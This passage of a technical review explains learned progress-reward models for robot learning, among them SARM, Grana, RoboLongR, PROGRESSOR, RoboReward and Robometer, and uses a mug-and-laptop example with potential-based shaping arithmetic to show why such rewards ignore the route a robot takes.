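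| Training method | Successes from a flat shirt | Successes from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all demonstrations | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Copying those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| RA-BC with ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| RA-BC with SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

With 12 attempts per cell, a difference such as 10 against 7 could be chance. The gap on crumpled shirts between SARM and the two unweighted policies is much harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that choosing good chunks helps more than choosing short videos. The experiment measured the finished fold and the time taken, but did not compare ways of handling the shirt that lead to the same fold.

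### A shared list of actions

SARM's stage estimator covers the stages of a single task, so every new task needs its own annotations and training. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces these stages with *action primitives*, basic actions that recur across tasks, such as grabbing, placing, pouring, sweeping and folding. The 21 primitives, derived from 200 hours of recordings covering 100 tasks, account for more than 90 per cent of the recorded time, and a further class covers the rest.

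The stage estimator identifies the primitive the robot is performing from about six seconds of video. A second network then estimates progress. It contains ten small subnetworks, called *experts*, and uses two of them at each step. The choice depends partly on the primitive, so sweeping and inserting, which look very different on camera, can use different experts.

SARM2 does not keep SARM's labels. Its training target is the share of time remaining, written as a negative number:

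r(t) = −(T − t) / T

T is the length of the whole attempt. In the T-shirt example, the moment when the shirt lies flat gets −0.70 in one video and −0.35 in the other, so the inconsistency that SARM's labels removed comes back. The primitives help the model recognise what the robot is doing, but they no longer determine the label at the end of each stage. Chen, Zheng and colleagues chose this target because they found that it made fine-tuning on robot attempts of varying length easier.

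The paper tested SARM2 on ten tasks, five common ones such as folding clothes and five less usual ones such as putting away an umbrella. The model's mean squared error on new demonstrations was 0.020, 44 per cent lower than the 0.036 of ReWiND, the best competing model. The abstract claims an 80 per cent improvement over the strongest baselines, which is close to the 77 per cent reduction on the five common tasks alone. Without the stage estimator the error was 0.034, so most of the improvement depended on the primitives.

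SARM2's scores also served as the reward for reinforcement learning on a real robot. In each of three rounds, the robot practised, SARM2 scored its attempts, and training updated the policy. People first annotated about 100 early attempts to adapt SARM2 to the robot's own mistakes. Success at folding shorts rose from 7 to 12 out of 12 when the shorts started flat, and from 4 to 8 when they started crumpled. Success at cleaning a whiteboard rose from 10 to 18 out of 20. Training with a reward only for final success gave 7, 2 and 11 respectively. Frequent feedback made the most difference when the shorts started crumpled and the robot had to spend up to three minutes flattening them.

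### Subtasks described in words

A fixed list of primitives has its own limits. Chen, Zheng and colleagues derived theirs from two-armed robots working at a table, and they note that other kinds of robot would need a new list. Grana takes its subtasks as written descriptions instead. Given an ordered list such as "place the wing, insert the screw, tighten it", the model first selects the unfinished subtask and then estimates progress on it. If k subtasks are complete, local progress on the next is p, and there are K subtasks in total, the score is

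(k + p) / K

All subtasks count equally, however long they take. In a nine-step assembly of a model aeroplane, a robot halfway through the seventh step scores 6.5/9, or 0.72.

Cao and colleagues also change the labels within a subtask, so that wasted time no longer counts as full progress. Annotators mark stretches of video as *suboptimal* if the execution is poor but nothing has physically failed, as when the robot holds a screw out of line with its hole. They mark stretches as *regressed* if a failure has undone the current step, as when the robot drops the screw. Everything else is *nominal*. Progress rises 20 times as fast in nominal frames as in suboptimal ones within the same attempt, and a regression resets progress within the subtask to 0. In one recording, the robot got about 88 per cent of the way through inserting a screw before dropping it. The label fell from 6.88/9 to 6/9, stayed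 there while the robot picked up a drill and put it back, and reached 7/9 once the screw was in. Annotators needed 1.5 minutes to label each minute of video this way, compared with 2.6 minutes when they assigned progress scores directly.

By these definitions, carrying a mug smoothly over a laptop is probably nominal. An annotation guide could ask people to mark the frames above the laptop as suboptimal. If 10 of 40 frames were marked, each marked frame would add 0.0016 to local progress and each of the others 0.033. The stage would still end at 1, because the method scales every successful attempt to reach full progress. But the marks could affect which actions the robot copies. Under the thresholds Cao and colleagues use for human demonstrations, an accurate model would give the marked frames half weight and the rest full weight.

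After training on 200 mostly short tasks, Grana could score tasks it had never seen. On 50 of these, its typical error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 20.7 per cent lower than the error of Robometer, a model that scores whole tasks and also learns from comparisons between attempts. Cao and colleagues then adapted several models to five long assembly tasks, using 15 labelled recordings per task, and Grana had the lowest error on all five. On the aeroplane task, it was off by 0.31 of a subtask, compared with 0.50 for SARM2 and 0.75 for SARM. With 100 recordings, these errors fell to 0.26, 0.46 and 0.49. All these errors are measured against progress curves that Cao and colleagues built with their own rules, so they show how well each model reproduces that definition of progress.

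Grana's scores also improved robots' success rates. On the aeroplane and a model car, a policy that copied actions weighted by these scores succeeded in 58 per cent of 12 trials per task. Copying the same data without weights succeeded in 42 per cent of trials on both tasks, while weighting by SARM2's scores succeeded in 33 per cent on the aeroplane and 42 per cent on the car. In a second round, every newly collected attempt had succeeded, so good actions could not be separated from useless ones by the final outcome. Weighting by progress still raised success from 50 to 75 per cent on the aeroplane and from 42 to 67 per cent on the car.

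Estimates of progress within a subtask can also guide a robot while it works. In a test on assembling a toy tractor, the robot compared possible next moves before acting whenever progress stalled or a subtask was skipped. It completed 9 of 10 assemblies with this comparison and 2 of 10 without it. *Reasoning on Call* (2026) describes a similar monitor, built on Robometer, that calls a reasoning agent when progress looks abnormal.

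### Steps credited out of order

To store an object in a drawer, a robot must open the drawer, put the object in and close it. If it closes an empty drawer, the last image looks much like that of a successful attempt. A model that judges progress by appearance may therefore reward the robot for skipping the middle step. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a reward model that keeps a memory of earlier events and trains on demonstrations with their steps rearranged.

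The method cuts each demonstration into segments. For about half of the simulated demonstrations, it also makes a copy with two neighbouring segments swapped. In the drawer task, a copy might show the robot opening the drawer, closing it and then placing the object. Frames before the swap keep their usual progress labels, and every frame from the first misplaced one onwards gets 0. Successful demonstrations contain no such examples because their steps are always in an order that works.

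RoboLongR gave the correct version a higher average score than its rearranged copy 90 per cent of the time in a test on 180 new demonstrations. ReWiND did so 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Robots trained with RoboLongR's reward succeeded in 31.8 per cent of attempts at 18 simulated tasks, compared with 22.6 per cent for ReWiND. The advantage was 14 percentage points on tasks whose steps depend strongly on one another and 4 points on tasks with a more flexible order. Without the rearranged copies, RoboLongR's success rate fell to 24.3 per cent. On four tasks with a real robot, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND succeeded in 10.

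Training on the rearranged copies teaches the model to penalise any departure from the demonstrated order, even a harmless one. If demonstrators always follow the same order, the model can learn it whether the owner wants it (closing the laptop before moving the mug) or nobody cares about it (setting out a fork before a spoon). Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their training can penalise valid orders and successful recoveries. They also use the progress score as the reward at every step, so a robot can sometimes collect more reward by lingering in a nearly finished state than by finishing.

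Rearranging segments doesn't change the images within them, so it provides no information about which route to take during transport. RoboLongR corrects its reward during practice, but only after three consecutive attempts at a task fail despite each scoring above 0.65. A mug that reaches B by way of the keyboard counts as a success, so it never triggers the correction.

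## How do models score progress over a whole task without marked stages?

SARM needs annotators to mark where each stage begins and ends, and Grana needs a written list of subtasks. Other models score a whole task without either. VIP measures how close the current camera image is to a picture of the finished task. PROGRESSOR and GVL rely on the order of frames in a video. RoboReward and Robometer learn from large collections of robot video labeled with how far each attempt got. A preference about how the task is carried out can affect the score only if one of these sources contains it.

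### Distance to a picture of the finished task

VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-training), a method from 2022, compares each camera image with a *goal image*, which shows the finished task. It doesn't compare them pixel by pixel. A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and VIP measures the distance d between the two lists. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, give its reward as the fall in this distance from one step to the next:

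r(t) = d(t) − d(t+1)

If a movement reduces the distance from 8 to 6, the robot earns 2, and if it then moves back, it loses 2.

The network learns from ordinary, unlabeled video. Training pulls together the representations of frames that are far apart in a video and pushes apart those of frames close together. According to Zhang and colleagues, the distance between representations is meant to reflect how reachable the goal is from the current state. HIRL's plain distance reward also measures how far the robot is from a goal, but it uses features that a designer chose.

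In the mug task, the goal image shows a full mug at B and an open laptop, whichever route the mug took. The images along the two routes differ, so individual steps may earn different rewards, but the goal image doesn't show which route the laptop's owner would prefer.

The method also needs someone to supply the goal image, and Zhang and colleagues note that such comparisons can be sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the layout of the scene. The distance between two images is the same in both directions, so it cannot reflect that cleaning up spilled coffee takes much longer than spilling it.

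### Time order in successful videos

PROGRESSOR also uses a goal image, but it learns progress from the position of frames in a video. Each training example has three frames from a successful video: a starting frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g. The label is the share of the way from i to g that the video has covered at j:

progress = (j − i) / (g − i)

If the start is frame 20 and the goal is frame 100, frame 40 gets a progress label of 20/80 = 0.25. The labels need no annotators, and one model can cover many tasks because the starting and goal frames show what the task is. This labelling assumes that successful videos show steady progress towards the goal, which Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of every task.

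The model predicts a bell-shaped distribution over progress instead of a single number. The reward is the distribution's mean minus 0.4 times its entropy, and the entropy is larger when the distribution is wider. The robot therefore gets less reward for reaching states where the model is unsure.

A model trained only on successful videos may overrate the clumsy movements of a robot that has just begun to learn. Ayalew and colleagues correct for this with *push-back*. While the robot practises, they keep training the model on the successful videos and add the robot's own attempts. For the attempts, the target is 0.9 times the model's current estimate, so an estimate of 0.60 gets a target of 0.54. Frames that look like those in the successful videos should recover their usual scores, while the scores of unfamiliar frames keep falling.

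Push-back, like REDS's check for unfamiliar images, could lower the score of any route that nobody demonstrated, whether it crosses the laptop or avoids it. In a simulated reaching task, the robot's return declined during training, possibly because push-back led the model to penalise movements that already closely resembled the expert's.

Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR on six simulated Meta-World tasks, using 100 expert trajectories for each. On drawer opening and hammering, it needed only 10 per cent of the allotted training to get more reward than the competing methods. They also trained a version on first-person kitchen videos and used its scores to weight demonstrations for a real robot. Each of four tasks had 40 demonstrations, half of them failures, such as missing a drawer handle by a few centimetres. The robot succeeded more often on average when trained with these weights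 than with weights from VIP or GVL. The test required the scores to separate successes from failures, but did not check whether they could distinguish between different ways of succeeding.

GVL (Generative Value Learning) requires no training on robot data. It uses an existing *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input. The model receives a task description and shuffled video frames, and estimates a completion percentage for each frame. GVL then puts the estimates back in chronological order. If the frames arrived in order, the model could produce plausible rising percentages without using their content. Shuffling makes this harder, but it doesn't specify what counts as completion. Zhang and colleagues regard scores from models without robot-data training as a rough guide based on general knowledge, which may need rescaling or thresholds before it can serve as a reward.

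Researchers often evaluate these models by *value-order correlation* (VOC). Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, calculate it as the Pearson correlation between the scores for the frames of a successful video and the times of those frames:

VOC = Σ(pₜ − p̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(pₜ − p̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²]

Here pₜ is the score at time t, and p̄ and t̄ are averages. A VOC of 1 means the scores rise in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear trend, and −1 means they fall in a straight line. For a four-frame video of a completed task, scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 give a VOC of 0.94. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a VOC of 1, even though the last score should be close to 1. A model that merely counted frames would also get a VOC of 1, because VOC measures how well the scores follow time.

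### A grade at the end of the attempt

In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) have a model give each whole attempt a single grade from 1 to 5. They chose this format after comparing three kinds of learned reward in simulation: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress in five grades. Robots trained with either progress reward did nearly as well as robots trained with the simulator's true reward, and much better than those trained with the learned success-or-failure reward. People can also assign the five grades more consistently than continuous scores.

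The grades follow a fixed set of rules:

| Grade | Condition at the end of the attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are not met |
| 4 | The result is right except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | The result meets every requirement |

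Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Lee and colleagues treat every demonstration they take from it as successful and give it a 5. A model trained on these alone would have no examples of lower grades, so they create some by editing the data. They change the instruction paired with a video, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot can become a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, or a failure to clean the pot. They also cut videos short without changing the instruction. A vision-language model then checks each new example against the grading rules. A second collection, RoboArena, supplies real failures, with progress scores from people who watched robots attempt the tasks.

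The resulting training set has 45,072 graded examples. Lee and colleagues used it to train the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model. They then compared 22 models, including their own two, on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. People had checked every grade in this benchmark, and none of its task descriptions appeared in the training set. They scored each model by its *mean absolute error*, the average gap between the predicted grade and the correct one. The table shows some of the results.

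| Model | Rank of 22 | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without this training | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The best model was therefore wrong by about two thirds of a grade on average, but its error on recordings of one two-armed robot was 1.394.

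This result depended on the edited examples. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without the shortened videos, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.075. Without the shortened videos or the mismatched instructions, it rose to 1.450. Much of what RoboReward learns about poor attempts thus comes from these edited examples.

Lee and colleagues also used the grades as a reward to train a real robot arm, then tested it in 20 trials per task. Success rose from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 80 per cent at opening a drawer. When a person judged each training attempt instead, the success rates were 75 and 90 per cent. With grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a commercial robotics model, they were 10 and 45 per cent.

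All five rules describe the attempt's final state. A full mug standing upright at B earns a 5 whether it passed over the laptop or around it. The editing methods don't change this, because a shortened video is graded on how far the delivery has progressed when the video stops.

### Three losses in one model

Robometer scores every frame, and it can also learn from failed attempts that nobody has graded. Liang and colleagues trained it on 1,059,370 trajectories, which can include several camera views of one attempt. The collection covers 21 kinds of robot and contains successful demonstrations, videos of people, simulations and failures. It also includes RoboReward's training examples.

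The model is a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters and three added outputs. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames. For every frame of the first video it predicts progress and the probability that the task is complete. It also predicts which of the two videos is better. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L(progress) + L(success) + L(comparison)

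For a successful video with T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each. The loss is lower when more of the probability falls in the bins nearest the target. The progress score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. Many recordings continue after the robot has finished, so Liang and colleagues looked at ten videos from each dataset and set a typical completion point. Frames after that point have a target of 1.

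The success loss trains the model to distinguish frames that show a finished task from clearly earlier ones. It skips frames just before completion, which are often ambiguous, and corrects for the small number of frames that show a finished task.

The comparison loss depends on q, the predicted probability that the first video is better. The loss is −log q if the first video is better and −log(1 − q) if the second is. With q = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the prediction is right and 2.30 when it is wrong.

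The Bradley-Terry model gives each of two trajectories its own reward and then compares the rewards. Robometer's comparison output uses both videos at once and doesn't produce a reward. When a robot learns from Robometer, its reward comes from the progress output, which needs only one video. Training on comparisons can still affect this reward because all three outputs share an underlying network.

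### What Robometer's comparisons compare

A comparison loss could in principle teach a preference about execution. Someone would only need to show the model two successful deliveries and label the one that avoids the laptop as better. Liang and colleagues collected no new human judgements of this kind. They construct the comparisons from existing data in three ways:

- They pair two attempts at the same task that had different results. A success counts as better than a failure, and where people have scored partial completion, the higher score wins.
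- They pair videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction is better, and the other has a progress target of 0 throughout.
- They pair a stretch of successful video with a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards. The forward version is better, and the progress target falls wherever the copy runs backwards.

The text prompt that accompanies each pair asks which video "makes more progress towards the task".

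None of these methods compares the mug's two routes. Both deliveries succeed and match the same instruction, so neither has the better result. Running a video backwards only reverses the mug's movement along the route it took. Some datasets also label attempts as suboptimal, and those labels could reflect a preference about the route if annotators had applied them to careless but successful attempts. In the example of a suboptimal attempt that Liang and colleagues show, however, the robot drops a marker on the way to a pen holder and fails to finish the task.

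Adding comparisons between routes would not fully solve the problem. The progress loss would still train the shared network to give both successful deliveries the same steadily rising score, while the comparisons would train it to score one route higher than the other.

How a movement is carried out does matter in a few of the training videos. One dataset, with 83 trajectories, includes tasks such as stirring three times, but the instructions for those tasks specify the motion.

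The existing comparisons are useful for separating good results from bad ones. Liang and colleagues measure this with *Kendall's tau*. Among all pairs of attempts with different results, it is the number the model ranks correctly minus the number it ranks wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. A failed, a partly successful and a successful attempt form three pairs, so ranking two correctly and one wrongly gives (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

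In simulation, researchers trained versions of the model on four sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and tested them on a fifth.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The version of Robometer trained only on progress labels had a VOC of 0.96 but was much worse at ranking attempts than the full version. On new recordings from three universities, the full version had a VOC of 0.94 and a tau of 0.64, compared with a VOC of 0.88 and a tau of 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model.

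### Learning on a real robot with Robometer's reward

In their main test of policy learning, Liang and colleagues started from π0, the general-purpose policy that the SARM experiments also used. A robot arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. It succeeded in 20 per cent of trials before training and in 85 per cent after about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward. With the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55 per cent. In a second task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. Its success rate rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

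Robometer's success output also decided when an attempt was over, so people only had to reset the scene. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RoboReward, because it was trained to grade whole attempts and here had to score attempts in progress.

Training with Robometer also taught the robot to avoid collisions, although the reward has no term for them. In these tasks, the robot had to avoid collisions to succeed. If the gripper approached the bowl from too low, the dish rack blocked it, and in the corn task the untrained robot tended to hit the rack and get stuck. A progress reward can teach a robot to choose a better route when the worse one stops it from finishing, but carrying a mug over an open laptop doesn't stop the robot from finishing.

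Liang and colleagues also tested whether irregularities in the score could reveal failures. On 100 attempts, 70 of which failed, Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. F1 combines the share of failures that a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Half of the failures were irreversible accidents such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too soon. Neither group includes cases like a robot carrying a mug over the keyboard without spilling.

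Robometer also does not directly measure contact force or grip stability, so it may miss problems with either until they become visible. Liang and colleagues say they did not train it to recognise safety-critical states. They suggest adding an output for this, alongside the one for success, and training it on safety labels.

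## Why can two different paths earn the same progress reward?

A progress reward can fail to favour the detour around the laptop for three reasons. First, if the robot's reward at each step is the change in its progress score, the total depends only on the first and last scores. Second, the labels used to train most progress models are the same for both routes. Third, a score based on distance to the goal can fall during the detour, so the careful route may earn less than the careless one. The first problem follows from arithmetic and remains however well a model has learned its scores, but a designer could change the labels and the distance measure.

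### Adding up the changes

Let Φ(s) be the progress score of state s, and let the reward for each step be the change in that score. Over three steps, the rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens over any number of steps, and without discounting the return is always

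Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*. The states that the robot passes through on the way have no effect on it.

For example, the robot carries the mug across a small grid from A at (0,0) to B at (4,0), with the laptop at (2,0). It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Its progress score is 1 − d/5, where d is the fewest moves needed to reach B, so A scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 and B scores 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses the laptop. The detour takes six steps, going up to row 1, along it and back down.

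| Step | Direct route | Score | Reward | Detour | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | 0.2 | | (0,0) | 0.2 | |
| 1 | (1,0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | (0,1) | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | (2,0), laptop | 0.6 | 0.2 | (1,1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (3,0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | (2,1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (4,0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | (3,1) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | | | | (4,1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | | | | (4,0) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | | | 0.8 |

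A better model would not change these totals. Suppose a model has learned that a mug above a laptop is a bad sign and gives that square a score of 0.1 instead of 0.6. The rewards on the direct route become 0.2, −0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, which still add up to 0.8. The robot earns 0.5 less than before when the mug arrives above the laptop, and 0.5 more than before when the mug leaves.

This cancellation is useful because without it a robot can earn reward by going in circles. In lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. When the reward is the change in a potential, the rewards over a full circle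 add up to zero.

The same trade-off appears on the mug's grid. If the robot lost no reward for moving away from B, the detour would earn 1.0 and the direct route 0.8, which is the order the laptop's owner wants. But the robot could also earn 0.2 every time it stepped away and back, without ever delivering the mug. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a bonus of this kind on simulated navigation tasks. In 20 training runs, no agent learned the task.

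### The theorem on potential-based shaping

Robots often earn a progress reward on top of another reward, such as 1 for completing the task. The standard result about this combination comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let R be the original reward, and add the term

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′ by action a. The theorem holds that every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R, and the other way round. This is *potential-based reward shaping*, which the EPIC distance ignores when it compares rewards.

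Q(s, a) is the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. Klassen shows that adding F changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The amount subtracted is the same for every action in that state, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. When γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state where no more reward is available.

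Ng, Harada and Russell also show that no other form of added reward gives this guarantee in general. A different term may be harmless in a particular environment, but proving that requires knowing something about the environment.

Shaping therefore keeps the original reward's preferences and adds none. If R includes a penalty for passing over the laptop, the penalty still applies after adding a progress term of this form. But if R only rewards delivering the mug, the progress term can't add a preference for avoiding the laptop, because it is designed to leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

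When a robot learns from progress alone, R is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal under R. By the theorem, every policy is then also optimal under the exact form of the shaped reward, including one that leaves the mug at A forever. The robot can therefore learn to deliver the mug only if its reward departs from the exact form. Usually the final score stays in the total, so ending at B earns more reward than ending elsewhere. This defines the task as finishing with a high score.

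### The end of an attempt

Robot training consists of attempts that end, and the theorem needs care at that point. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the return of a shaped trajectory with T steps as the original return plus

γ^T · Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The start term is the same for every policy. If γ is below 1, the end term shrinks towards zero as attempts get longer, but it can be large in a short attempt. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), the end term can change which policy is optimal. The usual remedy, which that paper credits to Grześ, is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, as *Event2Reward* does.

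With γ = 0.9 and B's score left at 1, the shaping terms on the mug's grid add up to 0.9⁴ − 0.2 = 0.456 on the direct route and 0.9⁶ − 0.2 = 0.331 on the detour. Setting B's score to 0 makes both totals −0.2, but the shaping term for the last step into B is then 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, which the reward for completing the task has to outweigh.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar show how little the total shaping reward depends on what happens during an attempt. In one of their tasks, a simulated agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid through the single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the attempt with a task reward of 0. Their potential runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and it is also 0 in the lava because the lava is a terminal state. The discounted shaping terms therefore add up to the same amount whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, and only the task reward differs.

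A harmful step can even earn more progress reward than a useful one. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava earns about 0.5 from the straight-line distance potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The theorem rules out lava as the best choice for a fully trained agent, but it doesn't cover what the agent does while it learns. In the experiments, the straight-line potential more than doubled the number of deaths in early training.

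The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Some progress models keep learning while the robot practises, so their scores for the same image change. *Event2Reward* avoids this by freezing its model before the policy starts to learn.

### What discounting does to plain differences

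Some methods leave the factor γ out of the progress term. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain until the robot reaches its goal. The reward for each step is the drop in that prediction, and training then discounts these rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

With plain differences and a discount, the two mug routes no longer earn the same:

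- over the laptop: 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.688
- around the laptop: 0.2 × (−1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590) = 0.537

The route the owner doesn't want now earns the higher return, because the detour's loss comes on the first step and counts in full, while its later gains are discounted. A milder discount narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. At γ = 0.99, the detour returns 0.770 and the other route returns 0.788.

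Rearranging the sum shows what has happened. For an attempt with T steps, the discounted return from plain differences is

γ^(T−1) · Φ(end) − Φ(start) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

where the bracket contains every score between the start and the end. These scores no longer cancel completely, and each returns with a weight of at most 1 − γ. The path therefore matters a little, and a model that gave the laptop square a low score would reduce the return of the direct route. But the weight on that square is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Even a score of 0 above the laptop would lower the direct route from 0.688 to 0.634, still well above the detour.

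| Reward for progress | Over the laptop | Around the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differences, no discount | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Plain differences, discounted by 0.9 | 0.688 | 0.537 |
| Exact shaping form, γ = 0.9, final score kept | 0.456 | 0.331 |
| Exact shaping form, γ = 0.9, end potential zero | −0.200 | −0.200 |

None of these versions gives the detour a higher total. Where the totals differ, the shorter route earns more because it is shorter, with or without the laptop there.

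### The same labels for both routes

The grid's score was written by hand, but most progress models learn their scores from labelled video. Those labels can omit the preference, so it can be lost before the robot adds up any rewards. For successful videos without setbacks, *Event2Reward* uses elapsed time as the label, as PROGRESSOR and Robometer do, and SARM does this within each stage. Two deliveries that differ only in route therefore get the same labels at corresponding moments.

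What a model learns from such labels depends on which routes the videos contain. Suppose they contain both routes, and the midpoint frame has a label of 0.5 whether the mug is above the keyboard or beside it. A model that predicts 0.3 for the frame above the keyboard has a squared error of 0.04, while a model that predicts 0.5 has zero error. Training therefore pushes both scores toward 0.5, even if the model initially gave a lower score to crossing the laptop.

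Suppose instead that every demonstrator carried the mug around the laptop. The training set then has no frame with the mug above the laptop. Two models that agree on every frame of the detour have the same training error, even if one would score a frame with the mug above the laptop 0.5 and the other would score it 0. Training could produce either model, depending on how the network generalizes to unfamiliar images, which nobody has chosen. The labels also don't record that the demonstrators meant to avoid the laptop.

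A model could learn the difference between the paths from examples in which crossing the laptop gets a lower label. Data collection often removes the most obvious of these examples. Chen and colleagues left videos with serious mistakes out of SARM's training data, so the model has no examples of what the demonstrators were taking care to avoid.

Adding failed attempts to the training data teaches a reward model to reject only the kinds of failed ending they contain. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point about models that judge whether a task has succeeded in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. Videos of coffee spilling onto a keyboard might teach a model to recognise a spill, but if the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard without spilling it, there is no failed ending for the model to recognise.

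*Event2Reward* goes further than most methods because it learns from setbacks within an attempt as well as from time. Its annotators mark where progress stalls, where the robot loses something it had achieved, and where it recovers. If a cup slips from the gripper and the robot picks it up again, training pushes the score after the drop below the scores before the drop and after the recovery. Nobody has to decide what percentage of the task is complete at the moment of the drop. But annotators mark a regression only when the robot loses a task state it had already reached. A robot that carries a mug over a keyboard with a firm grip has lost no such state, so the crossing produces no comparison.

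All this depends on how progress is currently labelled, and people could label it differently. Zhang and colleagues note that human annotators can capture things that elapsed time can't, including acceptable contact and unstated preferences about behaviour, although labelling every frame is expensive and subjective. If annotators marked every frame in which the robot passes over an open laptop as a setback, the model's score would drop there, but a robot rewarded for changes in the score would regain the loss when the score rose again. Better labels are therefore not enough unless the reward also prevents the robot from regaining that loss.

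### A detour that looks like lost progress

On the grid, the first step of the detour takes the mug from four moves away to five, so the robot loses 0.2. This step counts as going backwards in the score, even though it is what the owner wants.

Liang and colleagues discuss a robot that moves away from the goal for a good reason, such as pulling back to get a better grip. How a score treats this step depends on how the model defines progress. A score based on similarity to the finished scene can count it as lost progress. A score learned from elapsed time may count it as progress, but may do so whether or not the movement helps with the task. A score based on a written procedure can credit the step if the procedure includes it.

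Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) give an example of the same conflict in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid has two rooms joined by a hallway square. An agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the other. A grey field lies between the start and the hallway, and every step in it gives a reward of −1. All other steps give 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The best path goes around the field and has a return of 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. Any path through the field has a negative return, because the agent receives at least one −1 before the 1 at the goal, which is discounted more.

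The hallway is a natural subgoal, since the agent has to pass through it. Sutton and colleagues compare two ways of training the agent to get there:

- A *shortest-path subtask* charges 1 for every step until the agent reaches the hallway. The grey field costs no more than any other square, so the agent learns to walk straight through it.
- A *reward-respecting subtask* keeps the original rewards and adds a bonus for stopping at the hallway. The agent learns to go down from the start and around the field.

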